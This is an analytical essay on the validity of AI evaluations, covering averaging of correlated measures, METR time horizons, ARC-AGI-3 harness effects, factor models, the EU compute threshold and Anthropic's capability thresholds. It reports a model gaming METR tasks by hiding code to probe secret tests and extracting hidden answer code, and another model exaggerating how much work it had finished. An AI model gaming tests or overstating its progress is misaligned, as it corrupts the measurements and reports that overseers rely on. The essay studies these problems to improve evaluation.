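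In their best example, 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves on 22 traits, and assessors and teammates rated them on the same traits. The ratings agreed well on assertiveness, with correlations of 0.71 between assessors and teammates, 0.48 between assessors and trainees, and 0.46 between teammates and trainees. Thirteen of the traits passed a statistical version of the second condition for every pair of methods. But trainees' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness (0.48) than with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness (0.46).

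Bridgman tied each concept to a single procedure. Campbell and Fiske instead proposed "multiple operationalism", in which a concept is best represented by what several independent measures of it share with each other but not with measures of other properties. They asked only that two distinct methods agree to some extent. If the methods don't agree at all, they wrote, both may be poor, one may measure something else, or the supposed property may not be a single thing.

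Researchers can compare a measure with measures of only a few other properties, so their evidence that it is distinct is always incomplete. A measure of honesty that correlates only weakly with politeness could still mostly measure caution.

AI researchers often have only part of a matrix. Young, for example, used three classifiers to measure one property, faithfulness. That can show that the classifiers disagree, but not whether any of them was responding to something else, such as the length of the reasoning.

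### The limits of averaging

Evaluators often average several measures in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Suppose each of n measures equals the true value plus an error with variance s², and the errors of any two measures have a correlation of q. The sum of the errors has a variance of ns² + n(n − 1)qs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

s²(1 + (n − 1)q) / n

The table gives the result as a multiple of s²:

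| Measures averaged | q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

Averaging three measures that have equal error variance and unrelated errors cuts the error variance to a third of a single measure's. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the variance falls only to 87%, and adding more measures cannot bring it below 80%. Averaging two measures with unrelated errors halves the variance, so it is better than averaging a hundred whose errors correlate at 0.8.

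Shared errors also make measures agree more. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, two measures correlate at 0.5 when their errors are unrelated and at 0.9 when their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Choosing the pair that agrees more would therefore give a less accurate average.

When several measures omit the same facet of a property, the omission works like a shared error, and averaging their scores won't remove it. Three test suites that all ignore readability, for example, will overrate the same unreadable programs. Model judges from one family, like the three Claude models on Han and Kim's panel, probably share errors too. Campbell and Fiske advised choosing methods that differ as much as possible in where the data come from, who provides them and how people score them. For a coding agent, a record of how often maintainers later had to repair its changes would probably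 add more information than a fourth model judge.

The formula assumes that all the measures are equally accurate. If two measures have error variances of 1 and 9, and their errors are unrelated, their simple average has an error variance of (1 + 9) / 4, or 2.5, so the evaluators would do better to use the first measure alone.

### One model with three time horizons

In 2026 METR obtained three very different estimates of the time horizon of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from a single set of attempts. To estimate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then estimates how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. A horizon of ten hours refers to the time people take, not how long the model works.

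GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

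The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

A time horizon of 11.3 hours is about a day and a half of a person's work, and one of 270 hours is nearly seven 40-hour weeks. METR's earlier results suggested that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every four months. At that rate, going from 11.3 hours to 270 would take about a year and a half.

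METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model's limits. The figure of more than 270 hours was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. All three figures also depended on METR noticing the cheating, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats.

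Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails one honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success and 75% if the evaluators leave those attempts out. Without cheating, the model might have solved none of those six tasks, all of them or some number in between, so its honest success rate could be anything from 30% to 90%. The 75% figure is right only if the model would have done as well on those six tasks as on the other four, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard.

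These three rates come from the same ten attempts, so they are not independent measures, and their average has no useful meaning. The evaluators would learn more by closing the loopholes and running the six tasks again, much as Dan and colleagues did when they blocked agents' access to GitHub.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Undetected cheating would usually inflate such scores, so it is unlikely to have hidden a much more capable model. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

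METR has since changed its set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the November 2026 version adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should help with the limited range of the old set, but they don't resolve how to count cheating. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

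The time horizon might also combine separate abilities. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. He mainly compares the data with forecasts that extend METR's chart, so his argument is weaker evidence against METR's measurements themselves. But if the gap is real, Campbell and Fiske's list offers three explanations, one of which is that "the length of task a model can do" is not a single property. For example, a model may manage much longer tasks when a computer can check the result than when a person has to judge it.

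### One model with two scores on the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model uses with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

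The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries the model's written notes forward between moves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses the history when it becomes too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the history passed 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. The model had to keep working out each game again with only a partial record of its moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, as it does in its own products, the model's score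 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra confirm that the harness matters a great deal.

For Astra, the choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. ARC Prize tried six reasoning effort settings, and scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% result.

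ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to answer different questions. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes the scores easier to compare. The Provider Adapter lets each model use the memory features its developer designed for it. A business that plans to use Astra with those features will learn more from the 99.9%, but comparing Astra with a rival requires results for both models under the same conditions.

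The same interface may still be harder on some models than on others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on reasoning that the Standard harness discards, while a model trained to write thorough notes would lose less. ARC Prize believes a truly general AI could solve the games under the Standard conditions, so in effect it expects such a system to cope with this loss. The disagreement about which score matters more is therefore partly about whether deciding what to write down is part of the ability being measured.

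Comparing scores across the two harnesses gives a false picture of progress. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, or about 55 points instead of 92. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses and explains what each one preserves.

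Two scores for one model can't show whether the harnesses measure the same property in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because that requires a correlation across many models. If every model scored higher with the Provider Adapter and their ranking stayed much the same, the adapter would mostly be raising scores. If the ranking changed a lot, the two harnesses would probably be measuring partly different abilities.

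### Profiles and weighted indices

A profile gives a separate score for each facet. METR's November update contains something similar. Newsroom America reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check, but did worse on those that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Averaging these results with the coding scores would have hidden the contrast.

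But a profile often leaves readers without a ranking. Suppose two coding models have these invented scores out of 100:

| Facet | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 90 | 70 |
| Readability | 55 | 75 |
| No duplicated code | 60 | 75 |
| Ease of repair | 55 | 70 |

Model A is better on one facet and model B on three. A buyer choosing between them has to decide how much weight to give each facet. An index fixes these weights in advance and adds up the weighted scores. With equal weights, model B wins by 72.5 to 65. If passing the tests gets 70% of the weight and the other facets get 10% each, model A wins by 80 to 71. If the other three facets share the remaining weight equally, model A leads when passing the tests gets more than about 45%.

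A programmer who thinks good code is mainly code that works will give the tests a high weight, and one who has to maintain the code will give them a lower weight. They would have had the same disagreement over a definition of good code, but with an index it is at least about a number that others can see and change.

Weighting every facet equally is still a choice, because the result depends on how the evaluators divided up the property. If they split one of four facets, readability, into "clear names" and "clear layout", each of the five facets gets 20%, and readability's share rises from 25% to 40%. The spread of the scores matters too. If models' test results range from 20 to 95 but their readability ratings all fall between 60 and 70, the tests will largely determine the ranking even with equal weights. Evaluators can rescale every facet to the same spread, but then a trivial difference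 in readability may count as much as a large difference in test results.

Adding scores together also lets a high score on one facet offset a low score on another. That may be reasonable for readability and duplicated code, but few people would accept a medical model that recommends dangerous doses because it is also polite. Evaluators can set a minimum score for the facets that matter most, but they must then decide which facets those are and how high the minimum should be.

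### Letting the data choose the weights

Evaluators might hope to avoid these decisions by estimating the weights from the scores themselves. Psychologists do this with latent factor models, which explain the results of many tests by a few hidden abilities:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one system's test scores, f is the list of that system's hidden abilities, or "factors", L contains the weights that connect each ability to each test, and e is the error specific to each test. A computer estimates L from the correlations between tests. Tests whose scores rise and fall together get high weights on the same factor.

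In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied such models to 4,395 openly available language models and 19 kinds of task from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, following shuffled objects and interpreting logical formulas. In the plain model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. An earlier analysis of the same public leaderboard had called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability".

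Kearns thinks that this factor mostly stands in for model size, since larger models do better on nearly everything, so he built a model in which size influences the hidden abilities directly. He also converted the scores to a logistic scale, because accuracy can't go above 100% or, on multiple-choice questions, much below the rate expected from guessing. This model produced three main factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. He interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, common-sense reasoning, and keeping track of several steps.

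Kearns takes the change as a sign that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But he already got three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, when he converted the scores without adding size, so the conversion seems to have split the dominant factor. An analyst could find one general ability or three abilities in the same test results, depending on the scale used for the scores.

Adding size improved two statistics that balance fit against complexity, though other measures of fit became slightly worse. Kearns also tested how well his model predicted scores on a kind of task he had held back. Its average error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of it came from one of the 19 tasks.

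All 19 tasks in Kearns's study used multiple-choice questions, so it covered only one method, and he acknowledges that his results may not extend to open-ended questions. Campbell and Fiske illustrated this problem using tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, some in words and some in pictures. One general factor accounted for about 61% of the systematic variation in those tests. The factor could have been practical experience that helped with both subjects or, because every test was multiple-choice, skill at taking such tests. They thought nobody could interpret it without more varied methods.

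Even a well-estimated factor weights facets by how strongly they vary with the others, not by how much people care about them. If passing the tests has little connection with the other facets of code quality, a factor model will give it a low weight, even though a program that doesn't work is useless. Someone still has to decide whether to use the factor as a measure of good code.

### Reporting a range

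Evaluators can also calculate the result under every reasonable combination of choices and publish all the results, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. With five sets of criteria, four model judges and five prompts, there are 100 combinations. If model A beats model B in 97 of them, the conclusion hardly depends on the choices. If it wins in only 55, readers should know that before they trust a headline result based on one combination.

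In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out that researchers used to struggle to find any large-scale measure of an idea such as trust. With AI, they can now create many, and different measures may lead to different conclusions. Publishing the results of all of them has therefore become more important, because that makes it harder to pick out the few that look good by chance.

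Model A's 97 wins out of 100 don't mean there is a 97% probability that it is better, because the combinations share data and probably errors, and somebody chose which ones to include. A company could widen the range by adding foolish options or narrow it by leaving out inconvenient ones. For example, a reader who thinks cheating can never count as success would drop the highest of METR's three time horizons.

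A range also makes sense only when all the figures estimate the same quantity. The ten-task example has a true range because nobody knows how the model would have done without cheating. Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% are ARC Prize's measurements of two different things, so saying that its score is "somewhere between 63% and 100%" would wrongly suggest uncertainty about a single number.

The confidence interval for one measure can be narrower than the uncertainty about the property. In another 2026 study, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic had been improving its models since October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own benchmark index implied that improvement was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The narrower interval doesn't account for METR's other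 doubts, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them little thought and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the whole company's. Averaging 12 with 1.9 would have produced a figure that measured neither the individual's speedup nor the company's.

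If one measure is cheap and another is trustworthy, evaluators can use the second to correct the first. Dell and Rambachan explain that a random sample with trusted labels can support sound estimates even when an AI scorer is badly biased. Suppose a model judge approves 80% of 10,000 code changes. Maintainers review a random 200 of them and approve 70%, while the judge approves 82% of the same 200. The judge seems to overestimate approval by 12 points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 68%. A simple average of 80% and 70% would leave much of the judge's error in place. The corrected estimate also reflects the maintainers' definition of good code, so if they don't consider documentation, the 68% won't account for it either.

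## How should a property be defined when a rule or a release depends on it?

A disagreement about what a benchmark measures may have little consequence for researchers beyond an argument. The consequences are greater when a law applies only to models with a certain property, or when a company has promised extra precautions for any model that has it. The people who write the definition then have to consider who will apply it and who benefits from a particular answer.

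### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a speed limit of 100 km/h a rule and a ban on driving "too fast for the conditions" a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards.

A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to determine in advance which speeds are dangerous. It takes less work to apply, because drivers and judges don't have to determine that in each case. Suppose a rule takes 500 hours to write and one hour to apply to each case, while a standard takes 20 hours to write and 25 for each case. The rule takes less time overall once there are more than (500 − 20) / (25 − 1), or 20, cases.

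Rules also cover too much or too little. The speed limit penalises a careful driver doing 110 on an empty road and permits someone else to do 90 in fog. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question from the timing. Lawmakers could write a rule with different limits for fog, rain and lorries, which would fit the danger better but take longer to write and learn.

The companies that train the most advanced AI models spend heavily on each one, and they want to know before they start which laws will apply to it. This is a reason to prefer a rule, even though a standard might seem better on cost alone because there are so few of these companies.

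### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". *Article 51* of the Act applies this label to models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Two experts could easily disagree about whether a model meets this standard.

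The Act adds a rule to make it workable. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Engineers usually estimate the total as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the line. With half the text, it needs 6 × 10²⁴ and falls below. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, but can't test the model's capabilities until there is a model to test.

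The threshold misses models whose developers use computation more efficiently. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet DeepSeek's own benchmark results put the model close to the leading ones of the time. The threshold also doesn't account for how long a model reasons when someone uses it, although reasoning effort alone made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

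The threshold could include models it shouldn't. A developer with an outdated method and poor data could use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model that does worse than rivals trained with a tenth as much. A model that was among the best when it was trained will also stay above the threshold after newer models have far surpassed it.

The Act allows each mistake to be corrected. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer whose model is wrongly caught can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that the threshold misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number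 of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation and the number of registered users, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The number of users is included because the Commission may act on a model's impact as well as its capabilities.

Correction is likely to work better for models that are wrongly caught than for those that are wrongly missed. The developer of a wrongly caught model has a strong reason to complain and knows the model better than anyone. When a model is wrongly missed, the Commission or the panel has to notice it without help from the developer, who has every reason to keep quiet.

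The guidelines also cover attempts to stay under a compute threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines count the large model's compute as well as the small one's, at least when deciding whether the small one is a general-purpose model.

In early September 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, although the Commission has the power to change it. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes the number as an initial one that should change as algorithms and hardware improve, but doesn't specify whether it should rise or fall. To catch every model above some fixed level of danger, the Commission should lower the number as training becomes more efficient. But the Act's definition implies that the aim is to catch only the most advanced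 models, in which case the number may have to rise as developers spend more. The Commission has to decide between these aims to choose a new number.

### How a developer defines danger for itself

AI companies also set thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to testing its models regularly for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 applies the policy to one model that the company sells in two forms. Mythos has the looser safeguards. CB-1 and CB-2 are the company's levels for chemical and biological weapons. The cyber tier comes from a related compliance document.

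| Threshold | Key words | Evidence that stands in for them | Verdict on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use known types of weapon | Virology tasks and questions; a test of evading checks on DNA orders | Treated as crossed |
| CB-2 | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for novel weapons | Two biological prediction and design tasks; trials with experts | Not crossed |
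| Automated AI research | "fully substitute" for all research staff, or "dramatic acceleration" of progress | Staff's daily use; internal problems; a capability index | Not crossed |
| Cyber, Tier 2 | Conduct operations "completely and autonomously", with novel attack capabilities | Benchmarks of finding and exploiting software flaws | Not crossed, but "getting closer" |

For CB-1, the model scored above Anthropic's preset marks on most of the tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the mark was 0.80, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 0.221. On the DNA test, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because its scoring may reject designs that would work and accept ones that wouldn't, the same two faults as in the coding benchmarks.

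CB-1 concerns what a person with a basic science degree could do with the model over months of laboratory work, which none of these scores measures. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model passes the threshold, but applies the CB-1 safeguards anyway.

Mythos 5.1 scored high on one of the CB-2 tests, but Anthropic's verdict was negative. In that test, people or models study a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. Anthropic calls such tests "necessary but insufficient", and it based its verdict largely on what experts saw when they worked with the model. The experts rated its help from 0 to 4, and none gave it a 4, which means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The median among the biologists was 2, while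 two of the chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. Reviewers found that it rarely offered new ideas and that it reassured users about real obstacles until the users challenged it.

One exercise provides only weak evidence for or against the model being close to CB-2. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. These results may suggest that the model can make up for missing expertise. But CB-2 concerns a handful of world-leading specialists, not anyone with a relevant doctorate, and it requires a working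 result, whereas these teams only had to write a plan.

The wording of CB-2 is recent. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and for AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*) finds the new wording more specific but objects that the weapons threshold now covers only whether a model replaces scarce experts, and leaves out other ways it might help. For example, a model that let an ordinary team succeed by making it practical to fail many times first might not count. Anthropic made the definition more precise but lost some coverage, so a verdict of "not crossed" in September doesn't mean quite what it did in the spring.

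For cyber, the tests are precise but don't measure the whole property. In ExploitBench, the model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and tries to build a working attack. A program awards up to 16 marks for progress, and Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 in the basic setting. But building an attack on a flaw that someone else has already found and fixed doesn't show that a model can develop novel attacks by itself. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used similar terms for its highest cyber level, Critical, which covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Applying that definition still requires deciding how many systems count as "many" and how strong their defences must be.

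### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic once used automated AI research tasks to help judge whether a model had reached its research threshold. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of these tasks, so the tasks no longer distinguish a model that could replace researchers from one that is only good at the tasks. Anthropic did not run them on Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's daily work with Mythos 5.1. Staff found that the model often states guesses as facts, exaggerates how much it has finished and ignores instructions, and that it does not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic also uses CoBench, a set of real engineering problems from its own past. The model is given the company's code and messages as they stood at the time and has to find the cause of the fault. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score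 at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored well below that. It also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, which staff had found somewhat less useful. Anthropic suggested that this ranking might be a quirk of the test, and leaned towards its staff's impression where the test disagreed with it.

The second part of the threshold, "dramatic acceleration", is loose, and Anthropic checks it by looking for a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in progress. The words around the number need definitions too, and "acceleration" needs a baseline. Suppose the easy improvements had run out and AI research would have slowed to half its former pace, but AI tools brought it back to the old pace. Progress would be no faster than in the past, but twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic believes its use of AI has been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", so the choice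 of baseline could matter.

Anthropic measures the pace partly with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 and Opus 5 scored 160.73, with 95% intervals about ten points wide. The public report redacts other internal measures. Anthropic acknowledges that these measures lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration.

Asking the staff is quicker. In April 2026 Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the average answer was that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic nevertheless estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Both can be true. If AI makes a share p of the work four times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by

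1 / (1 − p + p/4)

which is 1.6 when p is half and reaches 2 only when p is two-thirds. But people may also misjudge their own speed. METR suspects that the staff's answers were too high, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model's research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1 and again reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

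### Who applies the threshold?

With thresholds this loose, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model is too dangerous to release without further precautions. Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns shows the problem. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be too easy for recent models and used simulated people as targets. These are good reasons to doubt the score, but the objection to simulated targets could have been raised before the model took the test. If a company can discount a result after seeing it, the threshold doesn't really bind the company.

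The usual objection to fixed thresholds is that they become outdated. If Anthropic had committed to using its old research tasks as a threshold, it might by now have had to declare its researchers replaceable while they were still correcting the model's mistakes. Fixed tests also give developers a reason to train for them, an example of Goodhart's law. Mythos 5.1 did strikingly well in METR's version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the model for similar tasks. On the two tests that needed the most judgement, the model was still below expert level. In line with this argument, Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk since February 2026, according to *Section 2* of an online summary by hugobowne.

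The reply is right about tests, but it doesn't follow that the developer should be the judge. In May 2026 METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but considered the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it. So an outside reviewer can also apply a loose definition, and can judge whether a verdict is well supported separately from whether it is correct.

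Outside review has been limited so far. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. It stated that it was not checking compliance with any of the company's thresholds, so nobody outside Anthropic was asked to decide whether the company had applied its own definition correctly.

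Before testing a model, a developer can also limit its own discretion by publishing which results would change its mind and what it will do if a test stops being informative. The 85% mark on CoBench is a step in this direction. A score below it counts against the idea that a model could replace researchers, although a higher score would not prove the idea.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

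A threshold can fail by missing a dangerous model or by restricting a harmless one. If missing one costs M and a false alarm costs F, precautions are worthwhile when the probability p that the model is dangerous satisfies

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 5%. A more drastic precaution has a higher threshold because its false alarms do more harm. If they are ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 10 / 29, or about 34%. It can therefore make sense to require extra monitoring for a model that probably isn't dangerous, but to require much stronger evidence before keeping it off the market. The formula assumes that the precaution works and that someone can estimate p, M and F, which nobody can do well for catastrophic risks. It still shows why using the same threshold for every purpose is a mistake.

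Anthropic's decisions roughly fit this pattern. It applies the CB-1 safeguards although it is unsure whether its models have reached that level, and it gave Mythos 5.1 expanded biological safeguards although it judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Such precautions can cause false alarms, and Anthropic expects the filters on Fable 5.1, the general release, to block some harmless work on computer security. In most of its products, an older model answers the blocked requests, so the user usually gets a lower-quality answer rather than none.

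When missing a dangerous model is worse than restricting a harmless one, the order of the tests also matters. For example, 10 of 200 models might have a dangerous capability, and a full expert review might take weeks. A quick, broad screening test flags all 10, along with 40 harmless models. Experts review those 50, wrongly clear one dangerous model and wrongly keep restrictions on four harmless ones. A narrower screening test might flag only six of the dangerous models and two harmless ones. Experts then have only eight models to review, but even if they make no mistakes, four dangerous models get through because nobody reviewed them. Experts can correct a screening test's false alarms but not its misses, so the first test should be broad, even if it flags many harmless models.

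This is the best argument for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is a poor definition of high-impact capabilities, but it may be good enough for deciding which models deserve a closer look, provided that few capable models fall below it. If efficient training makes capable models below the threshold common, the Commission could lower it or add a second trigger, such as a benchmark score, so that meeting either one is enough to start a review.

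Joining two conditions with "and" has the opposite effect. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that new obligations should apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also exempts a small company that trains a dangerous model, no matter how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may eventually need less computation, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

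The test for lifting restrictions should err in the opposite direction. A developer that wants its model exempted is asking the regulator to rule out a danger, and the worse mistake is to agree too easily. A low score on one benchmark might be enough to leave a model out of a first screening, but it should not be enough to release a model that the screening has already caught. For that, the regulator needs evidence on every facet of the capability, from people who have tried hard to elicit it.
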